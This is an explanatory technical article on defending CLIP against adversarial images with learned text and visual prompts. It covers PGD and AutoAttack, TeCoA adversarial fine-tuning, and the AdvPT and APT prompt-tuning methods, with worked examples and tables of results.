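# Adversarial prompt tuning for CLIP: defending a frozen vision-language encoder with learned prompts

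## What are CLIP, an adversarial image and a learned prompt?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that scores how well an image matches a short text. OpenAI released it in 2021. It can sort images into classes it wasn't specially trained to recognize. The user supplies the class names as text, and CLIP predicts the class whose text scores highest. Larger systems that answer questions about pictures, such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, also use its image encoder.

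Like nearly all neural networks that classify images, CLIP is easy to mislead. A person with access to the model can compute a change to the pixels, too small for a viewer to notice, that makes CLIP give a wrong class the highest score. Adversarial prompt tuning is a group of defenses against this. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines it as optimizing textual or visual prompts while the pre-trained encoders stay frozen, meaning that training does not change their weights. The main motive is to save computation. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues argue in *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) that retraining all the weights against attacks takes too much computation for large models, and that a few learned inputs are a practical substitute.

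### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has two encoders. The image encoder φ turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and the text encoder ψ turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each training step, they took a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and adjusted the encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. They used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and does not depend on their lengths.

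Classification reuses this ability, in four steps:

1. The image encoder computes the embedding φ(x) of the image x.
2. For each of the K classes, the user puts the class name into a template such as "a photo of a [class]", and the text encoder computes the embedding ψ(t_k) of the resulting text t_k. A fixed template of this kind is a hand-written prompt.
3. The model takes the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each text embedding.
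4. It divides the similarities by a number τ, the temperature, and applies a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that sum to 1.

As a formula:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The encoders learned τ along with their weights. Radford and colleagues capped the factor 1/τ at 100, because larger values made training unstable. With that factor, and with invented similarities for a picture of a cat, the calculation runs like this:

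| Text | Cosine similarity | Multiplied by 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a cat | 0.26 | 26 | 88.0% |
| a photo of a dog | 0.24 | 24 | 11.9% |
| a photo of a truck | 0.19 | 19 | 0.1% |

Without the factor of 100, the three probabilities would be 34.3%, 33.7% and 32.0%. The temperature never changes the predicted class, but it affects the size of the training loss and its gradients, which both training and attacks depend on.

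Once the class texts are fixed, their embeddings are constants that the user can compute once and store. CLIP then acts as an ordinary linear classifier on top of the image encoder, and Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates the classifier's weights. Changing the wording therefore changes the classifier, even though the image encoder stays the same. On ordinary images from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, they found that "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name, and that averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5. Wording matters partly because a bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them.

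### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is an altered copy z of an image x, with true class y, that satisfies two conditions:

$$\arg\max_{k}\ \cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))\neq y \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

An adversarial image must make the model give a wrong answer, and none of its pixel values may differ from the original by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single value. Papers write ε as a fraction of 255 because colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each value to move up or down by up to four levels. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, judge changes of 2/255 to be completely imperceptible and think that a user paying close attention could notice 4/255. Each change is tiny, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour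 values, and the attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each one.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested an undefended ViT-L/14, one of the larger CLIP image encoders, on ImageNet. It correctly classified 74.9% of unaltered images (its clean accuracy) and 0.0% of images attacked at ε = 2/255 (its robust accuracy).

The cat example helps show why a small change is enough. If an attack lowers the similarity with "cat" from 0.26 to 0.23 and raises "dog" from 0.24 to 0.26 and "truck" from 0.19 to 0.20, the probability of "dog" becomes 95%. *TIMA* (2024) tracks this with a logit margin, which is the similarity with the most confusing wrong class minus the similarity with the right one. Here the margin rises from −0.02 to +0.03, and the prediction changes from "cat" to "dog" when the margin crosses zero.

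#### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find such an image is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker wants to maximize the cross-entropy loss L = −log p(y | x), which is small when the model gives the true class a high probability. In the example it rises from 0.13 to 3.05. The attack on CLIP proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation δ, with each entry between −ε and ε.
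2. Add δ to the image, cut any pixel value that leaves the valid range back to its limit, and compute L from the class texts.
3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. This gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a change increases the loss.
4. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and move each entry of δ by a fixed step α in that direction.
5. Cut every entry of δ that now exceeds the budget back to −ε or ε. This is the projection.
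6. Return to step 2, K times in all.

Steps 3 to 5 fit into one line:

$$\delta\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta,y))\big)$$

An attack's success depends a good deal on its number of steps. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) uses three steps of size 2ε/3 to generate training images, where speed matters, and 100 steps of size ε/4 for evaluation. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 10,000 iterations for a harder task, forcing LLaVA to output an exact sentence of the attacker's choice, because the attack succeeded much less often with 500. A robust accuracy figure is therefore an upper bound, since it counts the images that one particular attack failed to break, and a better attack may break more of them.

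#### The CW attack and AutoAttack

Two other attacks recur in this literature. The first, the CW attack, is named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It replaces the cross-entropy loss with a margin loss, the difference between the scores of competing classes before the softmax. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) recounts their observation that the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish, which leaves the attacker without a direction. In CLIP, for example, if the right class leads by 0.1 in cosine similarity, the temperature's factor of 100 pushes the runner-up's probability down to about 0.005%, and the gradient shrinks with it. The margin loss does not flatten out in this way. Carlini and Wagner's original attack, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out in full, also minimizes the size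 of the perturbation instead of fixing it in advance, but the same loss works inside the PGD loop with a fixed ε.

AutoAttack comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that the authors of a defense cannot, by accident or otherwise, tune the attack badly:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with automatic step sizes.
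- Targeted APGD-DLR uses a different loss, a rescaled difference between class scores, and aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries to the model and uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Square Attack is especially useful against gradient masking, in which a defense hides useful gradients from the attacker but adversarial images still exist. Some papers run only some of the four attacks. The 0.0% above comes from the two APGD attacks alone, with 100 iterations each, and the other two could not have lowered the undefended model's accuracy any further.

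### What the attacker knows

PGD uses gradients, which for CLIP depend on both the image encoder and the text embeddings. An attacker therefore has to assume some prompt, so specifying what the attacker knows is more complicated than it is for an ordinary classifier.

An attacker may know CLIP's weights but not the prompt, since the weights are public and a company that uses CLIP may keep its prompt private. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) note in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* that AdvPT, an early prompt-tuning defense, assumes this kind of attacker. The attacker has to use a transfer attack, which means computing the adversarial image with a guessed prompt, such as the usual "a photo of a [class]", and hoping that the image also works against the real one. Transfer attacks can also work when the attacker knows even less. Schlarmann and colleagues computed adversarial images on OpenFlamingo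 and used them successfully against LLaVA, and vice versa. The two systems have different language models but share CLIP's image encoder.

In papers on learned prompts, "white-box" usually means that the attacker knows both the model's weights and its prompt. Li and colleagues tested how much knowing the prompt helps an attacker. On 11 datasets, they gave the model each of six prompts in turn and attacked it with images computed from each of the six. The attack was strongest when the attacker used the model's own prompt, except in one case, where another prompt did better by 0.06 percentage points. An evaluation that withholds the prompt from the attacker will therefore tend to make the defense look stronger than it is.

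If a prompt stays fixed after training, an attacker who has the model's weights and the prompt knows the whole defense. Some defenses, called test-time defenses, do further work when an image arrives, such as adjusting the prompt to that image. The attacker then has no single prompt to copy and must account for the adjustment itself. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defense is called an adaptive attack. Xing and colleagues, who propose a test-time defense, acknowledge that adaptive attacks have circumvented earlier test-time defenses built for ordinary classifiers.

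### Adversarial training and TeCoA

The most common defense against adversarial images is to train on them. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a min-max problem over the model's weights θ:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation with the highest loss for each training image. The outer minimization is the training, which finds weights that keep the loss low even on these worst cases. In practice the two alternate. For each batch, PGD generates adversarial images against the current weights, then one gradient step updates the weights to reduce the loss on those images.

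PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly. Madry and colleagues found that runs from different random starting points often ended at similar loss values. They took this as good evidence that the solutions are good enough, but PGD could still miss a worse perturbation. They also explain that the adversarial images have to be computed against the model being trained, because another group had trained on images computed against similar networks, and a PGD attacker with access to the trained model could still reliably fool it.

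Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, applied this to CLIP. Other papers call their method TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, and usually cite its 2023 version. It matters here because several prompt-tuning methods start from an image encoder that has already been through it. With p from CLIP's classification rule, and with its dependence on the image encoder's weights written out, the objective is:

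$$\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log p_{\phi}(y_i\mid z)$$

Training updates only the image encoder φ. The text encoder and the class texts stay fixed, and training moves the embedding of each adversarial image towards the text embedding of its true class and away from those of the other classes. Adversarial training that updates the weights of a pre-trained encoder is called adversarial fine-tuning. It produces a robust encoder, as opposed to the standard encoder that OpenAI released.

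TeCoA's training objective uses only the texts of the training dataset, normally the 1,000 class names of ImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that it does not protect the embeddings of images from other categories, which can shift a long way during training. They and others have proposed fine-tuning methods that keep the new encoder closer to the original. Any distortion caused by the fine-tuning also affects whatever is built on a TeCoA encoder, including learned prompts.

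"TeCoA" also refers to more than one encoder, so two papers that both report results on it may have started from rather different encoders. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), TeCoA was originally trained for 10 epochs with a 2-step PGD attack at ε = 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues found that 2 epochs with 10 attack steps and a different optimizer worked better, and later papers have adopted those settings. They also trained versions at ε = 2/255 and 4/255.

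### Learned prompts

Learned prompts for CLIP began as a way to raise accuracy on ordinary images, with no attacker in view. The trouble with hand-written prompts was that small changes of wording had large and unpredictable effects. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, mention a case on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, where adding the word "a" before the class name improved accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Their method, CoOp (Context Optimization), drops the search for words. Before the text encoder processes a text, it replaces each token with a vector of 512 numbers, and CoOp trains such vectors directly:

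$$t_k=[V]_1\,[V]_2\,\dots\,[V]_M\,[\mathrm{class}_k]$$

A learned text prompt consists of M trainable vectors [V], which replace "a photo of a" and leave the vector for the class name unchanged. These vectors need not correspond to real words, and Zhou and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to interpret them.

In the experiments, CoOp trains on 1 to 16 labeled images per class. For each image, it computes the class probabilities with the rule given earlier and takes the cross-entropy loss. It then backpropagates through the frozen text encoder and updates only the vectors [V]. With the default M = 16, all classes can share one set of 16 × 512 = 8,192 trainable numbers. Each class can instead have its own set, which Zhou and colleagues found useful for some fine-grained tasks. On ImageNet, however, separate sets come to about 8.2 million numbers, and training more numbers requires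 more data. With 16 images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points on average over 11 datasets, all on unaltered images.

Adversarial prompt tuning puts the two ideas together. It keeps the min-max problem of adversarial training but minimizes over the prompt vectors v, where TeCoA minimizes over the encoder's weights. In the notation of this section, the formulation that Chen and colleagues give is:

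$$\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,t(v),\,y)\Big]$$

Here t(v) stands for the class texts with the learned vectors in place. v can also be a visual prompt, which is a set of trainable inputs on the image side. A visual prompt is either a pattern of pixels that the defender adds to every image before it enters the encoder or a set of additional tokens inside the encoder. Most of the CLIP image encoders in this literature are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process one vector per patch, so the defender can add trainable vectors to that sequence just as [V] is added to the words. Mao and colleagues used their adversarial loss to train visual prompts as well as the encoder's weights.

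A pixel prompt and an adversarial perturbation are both patterns added to an image. The defender learns one prompt for all images, and it can be visible. The attacker computes a new perturbation for each image, within ε, and can do so after the defender has finished learning the prompt.

Joint prompts are text and visual prompts trained together, often with links between the corresponding layers of the two encoders. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) and *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) both use them.

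| Approach | Image encoder | Text encoder | Trainable part | Embeddings that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | frozen | frozen | none | none |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (TeCoA) | trained | frozen | weights of the image encoder | image |
| Text prompt | frozen | frozen | vectors beside the class name | text |
| Visual prompt | frozen | frozen | pixels added to the image, or tokens in the image encoder | image |
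| Joint prompt | frozen | frozen | text vectors and visual tokens | both |

In the table, "frozen" means that the image encoder's weights don't change while the prompt is being trained. The encoder may be the standard one or a robust one such as TeCoA's, which was adversarially fine-tuned beforehand. Li and colleagues, for example, learn their text prompts using TeCoA encoders.

The prompts in the table can also differ in when they are learned. CoOp and the adversarial methods modeled on it learn a prompt once, from labeled images, and then use it unchanged. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the prompt separately for each incoming image. That image has no label, so these methods cannot use the cross-entropy loss above and need an objective they can compute from the image alone.

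## How can a change of text protect against a changed image?

A text prompt can change only which class CLIP assigns to an image embedding. It has no effect on the image, the perturbation or the image encoder, so if an attack moves the embedding of a cat picture, no prompt can move it back. A different prompt can sometimes still make CLIP classify the picture as a cat, depending mainly on how far the attack can move the embedding.

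### Class texts as boundaries

Let f(x) be the image embedding and w_k the embedding of the text for class k, both scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is then the inner product f(x)·w_k. Radford and colleagues describe a linear classifier with the text embeddings w_k as its weights and no bias term.

CLIP scores class y above class j when f(x)·(w_y − w_j) is positive. The boundary between the two classes is the set of embeddings that are equally similar to both texts, where this product is zero. It is a flat surface through the origin, perpendicular to w_y − w_j. A new text prompt changes the text embeddings, which rotates the boundary about the origin. ImageNet's 1,000 classes have 499,500 such boundaries, one for each pair, and a prompt shared by all classes moves them all at once.

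### The condition for robustness

An image x with true class y is robust at budget ε if

$$f(x+\delta)\cdot(w_y-w_j)>0\qquad\text{for every }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\text{ and every }j\neq y.$$

The left side is the lead of the right class over class j on the attacked image. It splits into two parts:

$$f(x+\delta)\cdot(w_y-w_j)=\underbrace{f(x)\cdot(w_y-w_j)}_{\text{lead on the unaltered image}}+\underbrace{\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)\cdot(w_y-w_j)}_{\text{change caused by the attack}}$$

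In the earlier cat example, "cat" led "dog" by 0.02 on the unaltered image. The attack shifted the difference by 0.05 in favor of "dog", which put "cat" 0.03 behind and made the answer wrong.

A text prompt can help by increasing the original lead or by reducing how much the attack changes it. To reduce the change, the prompt can turn w_y − w_j until it is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the attack moves the embedding, since movement parallel to the boundary does not affect the lead. CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves some room to turn the boundaries. But the same prompt has to work for every image and every pair of classes, and an attacker who sees the new boundaries can look for a different direction.

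### An example with angles

In two dimensions, an angle fully describes a vector of length 1, and the boundary between two classes lies halfway between the angles of their text embeddings. Suppose a cat image's embedding lies at 10° and a dog image's at 55°, and the "cat" text has a smaller angle than the "dog" text. CLIP then classifies images below the boundary as "cat" and images above it as "dog".

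If an attack within the budget can shift either embedding by 25°, the cat can reach 35° and the dog can fall to 30°. The boundary would have to lie above 35° to protect the cat and below 30° to protect the dog, so no boundary protects both. Now suppose that a robust encoder limits the shift to 10° and, for simplicity, leaves the unaltered images where they were. The cat can then reach only 20° and the dog only 45°, and any boundary between those angles protects both. The table gives the result for three pairs of texts, all of which classify the unaltered images correctly:

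| Angles of the "cat" and "dog" texts | Boundary | Protected against a 25° shift | Protected against a 10° shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 30° | 15° | dog only | dog only |
| 10° and 55° | 32.5° | neither | both |
| 25° and 55° | 40° | cat only | both |

With the robust encoder, the texts at 0° and 30° leave the cat exposed only because the boundary is too close to it, and a better text prompt fixes this. A boundary can protect both images only if the shift is less than half the gap between them, or 22.5° here. With the 25° shift, changing the texts therefore only changes which images the attacker can break. Even texts at 10° and 55°, which match the images perfectly, protect neither.

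### What no text prompt can fix

When the ranges overlap, the problem is not just that the boundary is straight. An embedding at 32° could have come from either image, so no rule that uses only the embedding can be right in both cases. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, put this in general form. Two images u and v with different labels are in conflict if the attacker can alter each of them, within the budget, so that the encoder gives both the same embedding. The smallest budget at which this happens is

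$$\varepsilon^*_f(u,v)=\inf_{\tilde u,\tilde v:\ f(\tilde u)=f(\tilde v)}\ \max\big(\|\tilde u-u\|,\ \|\tilde v-v\|\big).$$

Once the budget is large enough for a conflict, a classifier on top of f can protect at most one of the two images. The formula depends on the encoder but not on any text embedding, so no text prompt can raise this threshold. Bhagoji and colleagues computed the limits for small networks on two-class problems with simple pictures of digits and clothing, so their results don't provide an estimate for CLIP. They also found that PGD was poor at finding conflicts and wrote a separate algorithm for it.

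The limit for CLIP's classifier is stricter, because its boundaries are flat. If f·(w_y − w_j) is positive for a set of embeddings, it is also positive for every weighted average of them. A text prompt can therefore fail even when the two ranges don't overlap, for example when one curls around the other. The text embeddings must also come from the frozen text encoder, with the class names in the prompt, so the defender has less freedom to place them than the table of angles assumes.

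According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), any linear classifier with a low error rate must have low robustness if the means of the two classes lie close together. CLIP's linear classifier takes image embeddings as input, so classes with similar embeddings should be the hardest to protect. The results of Li and colleagues for hand-written prompts on a TeCoA encoder, attacked at ε = 4/255, fit this expectation. On Caltech101, which contains everyday objects, clean accuracy was 77.4% and robust accuracy was 42.8%, so more than half of the correct answers survived the attack. On FGVC Aircraft, where the classes are types of aircraft, the figures were 7.0% and 0.5%, so only about one correct answer in fourteen survived. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this is only weak support.

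How close does a learned text prompt come to the best possible boundaries? Li and colleagues offer a partial check, since they also trained an ordinary linear layer on the same frozen TeCoA encoder. The layer replaces the text encoder altogether and can put its boundaries anywhere. These are the averages over 11 datasets at ε = 4/255:

| Classifier on the frozen encoder | Robust accuracy, 1 training image per class | Robust accuracy, all training images |
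|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts (no training) | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Learned text prompt, shared by all classes | 11.4% | 24.8% |
| Learned text prompt, separate for each class | 8.1% | 27.0% |
| Trained linear layer | 8.5% | 27.5% |

("All" means 100 images per class for ImageNet.) With plenty of data, the linear layer beats the separate text prompts by only half a percentage point. This suggests that the frozen image encoder limits the learned prompts more than the text encoder does, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that their text prompts gave no gain on a standard encoder. The check isn't conclusive, because the linear layer underfitted on ImageNet and may not be the best linear classifier available. With one image per class, the linear layer did worse than hand-written prompts, while the shared text prompt did slightly better than them. Having to go through the text encoder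 seems to help when data is scarce.

### Why visual prompts are different

A visual prompt changes the image embedding, so the limit above does not apply to it in the same way. With a pixel prompt v, the encoder computes f(x + δ + v) instead of f(x + δ). The attacker can now reach the embeddings around f(x + v), which may span a narrower range than those around f(x). In the angle example, a visual prompt could in principle reduce the shift from 25° to 10° without retraining the encoder.

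Adding v can protect against the perturbation δ only because the encoder is nonlinear. With a linear encoder, v would shift every embedding by the same vector, and δ would move the embedding exactly as far as it would without v. Trainable tokens inside a vision transformer have a more direct effect, since they change what the encoder computes from the image.

Conflicts between images can still occur, but the smallest budget that causes one now depends on both the encoder and the visual prompt. Training can raise this budget, but success isn't guaranteed because the weights stay frozen and a single prompt has to serve all images.

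### Which boundaries the attacker aims at

The robustness condition covers every allowed perturbation, whereas a real attack tries only some of them. The class texts determine which ones. If p_j is the probability that CLIP gives class j, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the embedding is

$$\nabla_f L=-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,(w_y-w_j).$$

PGD backpropagates this gradient through the image encoder to the pixels. It pushes the image embedding towards the decision boundaries, giving most weight to the incorrect classes to which CLIP already assigns high probability. An attacker who computes the gradient with texts other than the classifier's pushes the embedding in a somewhat different direction, and uses part of the perturbation budget on movement parallel to the real boundaries.

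An attacker may also ignore the class texts and move the embedding as far as possible from its original position. In the 25° example, such an attack might shift both images downwards, the cat to −15° and the dog to 30°. A boundary at 20° then classifies both correctly, although the condition for robustness fails. An attacker who knows the boundary would instead shift the cat upwards to 35°, where it is classified as a dog.

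AdvPT, an early defense designed for an attacker who does not know the prompt, uses this kind of attack in training. In *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) computed adversarial images once, by maximizing the difference between the attacked and original embeddings. They stored the attacked embeddings and trained the text prompt to classify them correctly, without running the image encoder again. Because the stored embeddings stay fixed, training changes only the boundaries between classes.

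Zhang and colleagues' PGD test, at ε = 16/255, likewise did not use the class texts. On a standard ViT-B/16 encoder, the learned prompt raised accuracy on attacked flower images from 6.4% to 37.4%. To see whether extra training data alone explained the gain, they also tested a linear classifier trained on unaltered images. Its accuracy was 4.1% to 13.8% on seven datasets, compared with 27.2% to 55.4% for AdvPT. Fitting the boundaries to attacked embeddings therefore helps against attacks of the same kind. But the test did not include attacks aimed at the new boundaries, so these figures do not show that the boundaries satisfy the robustness condition.

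### Six prompts against six prompts

The six-prompt experiment by Li and colleagues, mentioned earlier, measures how much the attacker's choice of texts matters. Four of the prompts were ordinary, and two consisted of random letters or digits. The encoder was a ViT-B/32, and the attack was PGD with 100 steps. The values match their other results for a TeCoA encoder at ε = 4/255, so that is very probably the setting. Each entry is the robust accuracy in percent, averaged over 11 datasets, with the lowest value in each row in bold:

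| Defender's prompt | Attack: class name only | Attack: "a photo of a" | Attack: "an image of a" | Attack: "this is a photo of a" | Attack: letters | Attack: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [class] | **9.97** | 10.47 | 10.53 | 10.62 | 12.18 | 11.25 |
| a photo of a [class] | 11.32 | **10.40** | 10.59 | 10.67 | 13.61 | 12.56 |
| an image of a [class] | 11.16 | 10.47 | **10.42** | 10.71 | 13.40 | 12.36 |
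| this is a photo of a [class] | 11.45 | **10.55** | 10.70 | 10.61 | 13.81 | 12.61 |
| nsek ljsd iofw enjk [class] | 9.52 | 9.72 | 9.73 | 9.77 | **8.53** | 9.59 |
| 9765 2346 1231 0897 [class] | 9.89 | 10.16 | 10.16 | 10.23 | 11.07 | **9.40** |

Comparing the entries in a row shows how much the attack weakens when the attacker guesses the wrong prompt. Among the three wordings with "photo" or "image", it weakens by at most about 0.3 percentage points, presumably because their text embeddings, and therefore their decision boundaries, are similar. The largest drop, 3.26 points, occurs when the attacker uses random letters against "this is a photo of a [class]". An attacker is unlikely to choose those letters by accident, so a defender gains very little by keeping an ordinary prompt secret.

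A secret nonsense prompt protects no better than an ordinary prompt the attacker knows. With random letters, accuracy under attack is at most 9.77% even when the attacker guesses the prompt wrong, compared with 10.40% for "a photo of a [class]" when the attacker knows it. Secrecy matters more for learned prompts. In Li and colleagues' simulations, using any of these six texts in place of the real prompt weakened the attack by at least 10 percentage points.

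The lowest value in each row is the defender's worst case. It ranges from 8.53% for the random letters to 10.55% for "this is a photo of a [class]", a difference of two percentage points from wording alone. Some of this gap may come from images that CLIP misclassifies with the nonsense prompt even without an attack, since the comparison covers only robust accuracy. The three wordings with "photo" or "image" differ by at most 0.15 points, so rephrasing a sensible prompt by hand makes almost no difference. Li and colleagues still took the sensitivity to wording as a reason to search beyond real words and train the prompt vectors on adversarial images.

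## How is a robust text prompt learned?

Training a prompt on adversarial images is difficult because the strongest attack targets the decision boundaries that the current prompt creates, and these move whenever training updates the prompt. Images that fooled the model at the start may no longer fool it by the end. Two early methods, whose names both abbreviate "adversarial prompt tuning", deal with this differently. AdvPT (2023) attacks each training image once, before training the prompt, and reuses the resulting images throughout. APT (2024), by Li and colleagues, attacks the images again at every training step, using the current prompt.

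### AdvPT: one attack per image

AdvPT has two stages. In the first, Zhang and colleagues build what they call an adversarial embedding bank:

1. For each training image x, run 10 steps of PGD against the image encoder f, with ε = 8/255. The attack maximizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of difference, between the embeddings of the altered and the original image. No class text enters the calculation.
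2. Pass the finished adversarial image through the encoder and store its embedding. With N images and embeddings of length L, the bank is an N × L matrix.
3. Discard the image encoder.

In the second stage, they fit the prompt to the bank:

4. Put M = 32 trainable vectors in front of each of the K class names, and compute the text embeddings with the frozen text encoder. Together they form an L × K matrix T.
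5. Draw a batch of b stored embeddings, a b × L matrix B. The product BT contains the similarity of each stored embedding to each class text.
6. Compute the cross-entropy loss, backpropagate it through the text encoder, and update only the 32 vectors.
7. Return to step 4, for 100 passes through the bank, or 5 for ImageNet.

The second stage is ordinary classification with fixed inputs. In the notation used earlier, it solves

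$$\min_{v}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,t(v),\,y_i\big)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \delta_i=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_i),\,f(x_i+\delta)\big).$$

The formula for δ_i does not include the prompt v. AdvPT therefore replaces the inner maximization of adversarial training, which searches for the worst perturbation for the current prompt, with a perturbation that stays fixed as the prompt changes. This saves time because the image encoder never runs during the second stage. It also saves memory because a ViT-B/16 embedding has 512 numbers, far fewer than the image has colour values.

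The design suits the attacker Zhang and colleagues assumed, who does not know the prompt. *NAP-Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares six of AdvPT's seven authors, calls this a restricted threat model and switches to an attacker who maximizes the cross-entropy loss with the learned prompt in place. It also criticizes AdvPT for using only text prompts and inserting them at only one layer.

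### APT: a new attack at every step

Li and colleagues assumed from the start that the attacker knows the prompt. One training step of APT runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 32 labeled images, and join the current vectors v to the class names to form the class texts t(v).
2. Start from a random perturbation of each image and take three PGD steps of size 2ε/3, increasing the cross-entropy loss with the texts t(v).
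3. Compute the loss on the finished adversarial images, with the same texts.
4. Backpropagate this loss through the text encoder, update v, and discard the adversarial images.

Three steps of 2ε/3 add up to 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, so a perturbation entry that starts at the wrong end can still reach the right one. The sample command in *APT*, TreeLLi's code repository for the method, uses these settings, with a budget of 4/255 and three steps of 2.67/255.

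PGD backpropagates through the image encoder to reach the pixels, so APT needs the encoder throughout training even though the encoder's weights never change. With 16 images per class, APT makes 200 passes through most of the datasets. At three PGD steps per pass, it takes 600 steps for each image, compared with AdvPT's 10.

| | AdvPT | APT |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoders in the experiments | standard ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | TeCoA ViT-B/32 and ResNet50 |
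| What the training attack maximizes | change in the image embedding | cross-entropy with the current prompt |
| Attacks on each training image | one in total | one per pass through the data |
| Training budget ε | 8/255 | 1/255 or 4/255 |
| Usual number of vectors | 32 | 16 |
| Assumed attacker knows the prompt | no | yes |

The two differ in too many ways for their published results to show which training attack is better. Li and colleagues tested the choice of training attack separately.

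### Which prompt should the training attack use?

They considered three ways to choose the texts for the training attack:

- **Constant** always attacks with "a photo of a [class]", whatever the learned prompt looks like. The attack solves max over δ of L(x + δ, t\*, y), where t\* is this fixed text.
- **On-the-fly** attacks with the current prompt, as in the steps above: max over δ of L(x + δ, t(v), y).
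- **Perturbed** also lets the attack alter the prompt: max over δ and δ′ of L(x + δ, t(v) + δ′, y). The text perturbation δ′ starts at zero and takes gradient steps with a step size α′. The aim is to produce harder training images.

The comparison used 16 training images per class, 16 vectors and ε = 4/255, with vectors either shared by all classes or separate for each class. The figures are averages over 11 datasets, in percent:

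| Training attack | Robust: shared | Robust: separate | Clean: shared | Clean: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12.30 | 11.13 | 44.42 | 43.52 |
| On-the-fly | 20.19 | 20.68 | 51.06 | 54.21 |
| Perturbed, α′ = 0.1 | 17.99 | 19.42 | 53.31 | 55.10 |
| Perturbed, α′ = 0.01 | 19.99 | 20.66 | 52.01 | 54.25 |
| Perturbed, α′ = 0.001 | 20.25 | 20.69 | 51.60 | 54.24 |

Hand-written prompts reach 10.3% robust accuracy in the same test. Learned prompts with shared vectors improve on this by 9.9 percentage points when trained against on-the-fly attacks, but by only 2.0 when trained against constant attacks, so fixing the attack prompt loses about four fifths of the gain.

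For example, suppose that with the text "a photo of a", a cat image's cosine similarity to "cat" is 0.02 higher than to "dog" and 0.04 higher than to "fox". After multiplication by 100, "dog" has about 7 times the probability of "fox", so PGD pushes the image mainly towards "dog". If the defender stores the resulting image and trains on it, the loss falls when the prompt moves the dog boundary away, even if this brings the fox boundary closer. Suppose the margins are then 0.05 over "dog" and 0.02 over "fox". A new attack would give "fox" about 20 times the weight of "dog", but the stored images include none pushed towards "fox". On-the-fly training would generate one at the next step.

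In the transfer tests mentioned earlier, a shared prompt trained on-the-fly with all the training data had a robust accuracy of 24.8% against adversarial images computed with the learned prompt, but 35.3% against those computed with "a photo of a". By the end of training, the constant strategy would therefore supply images that are much too easy.

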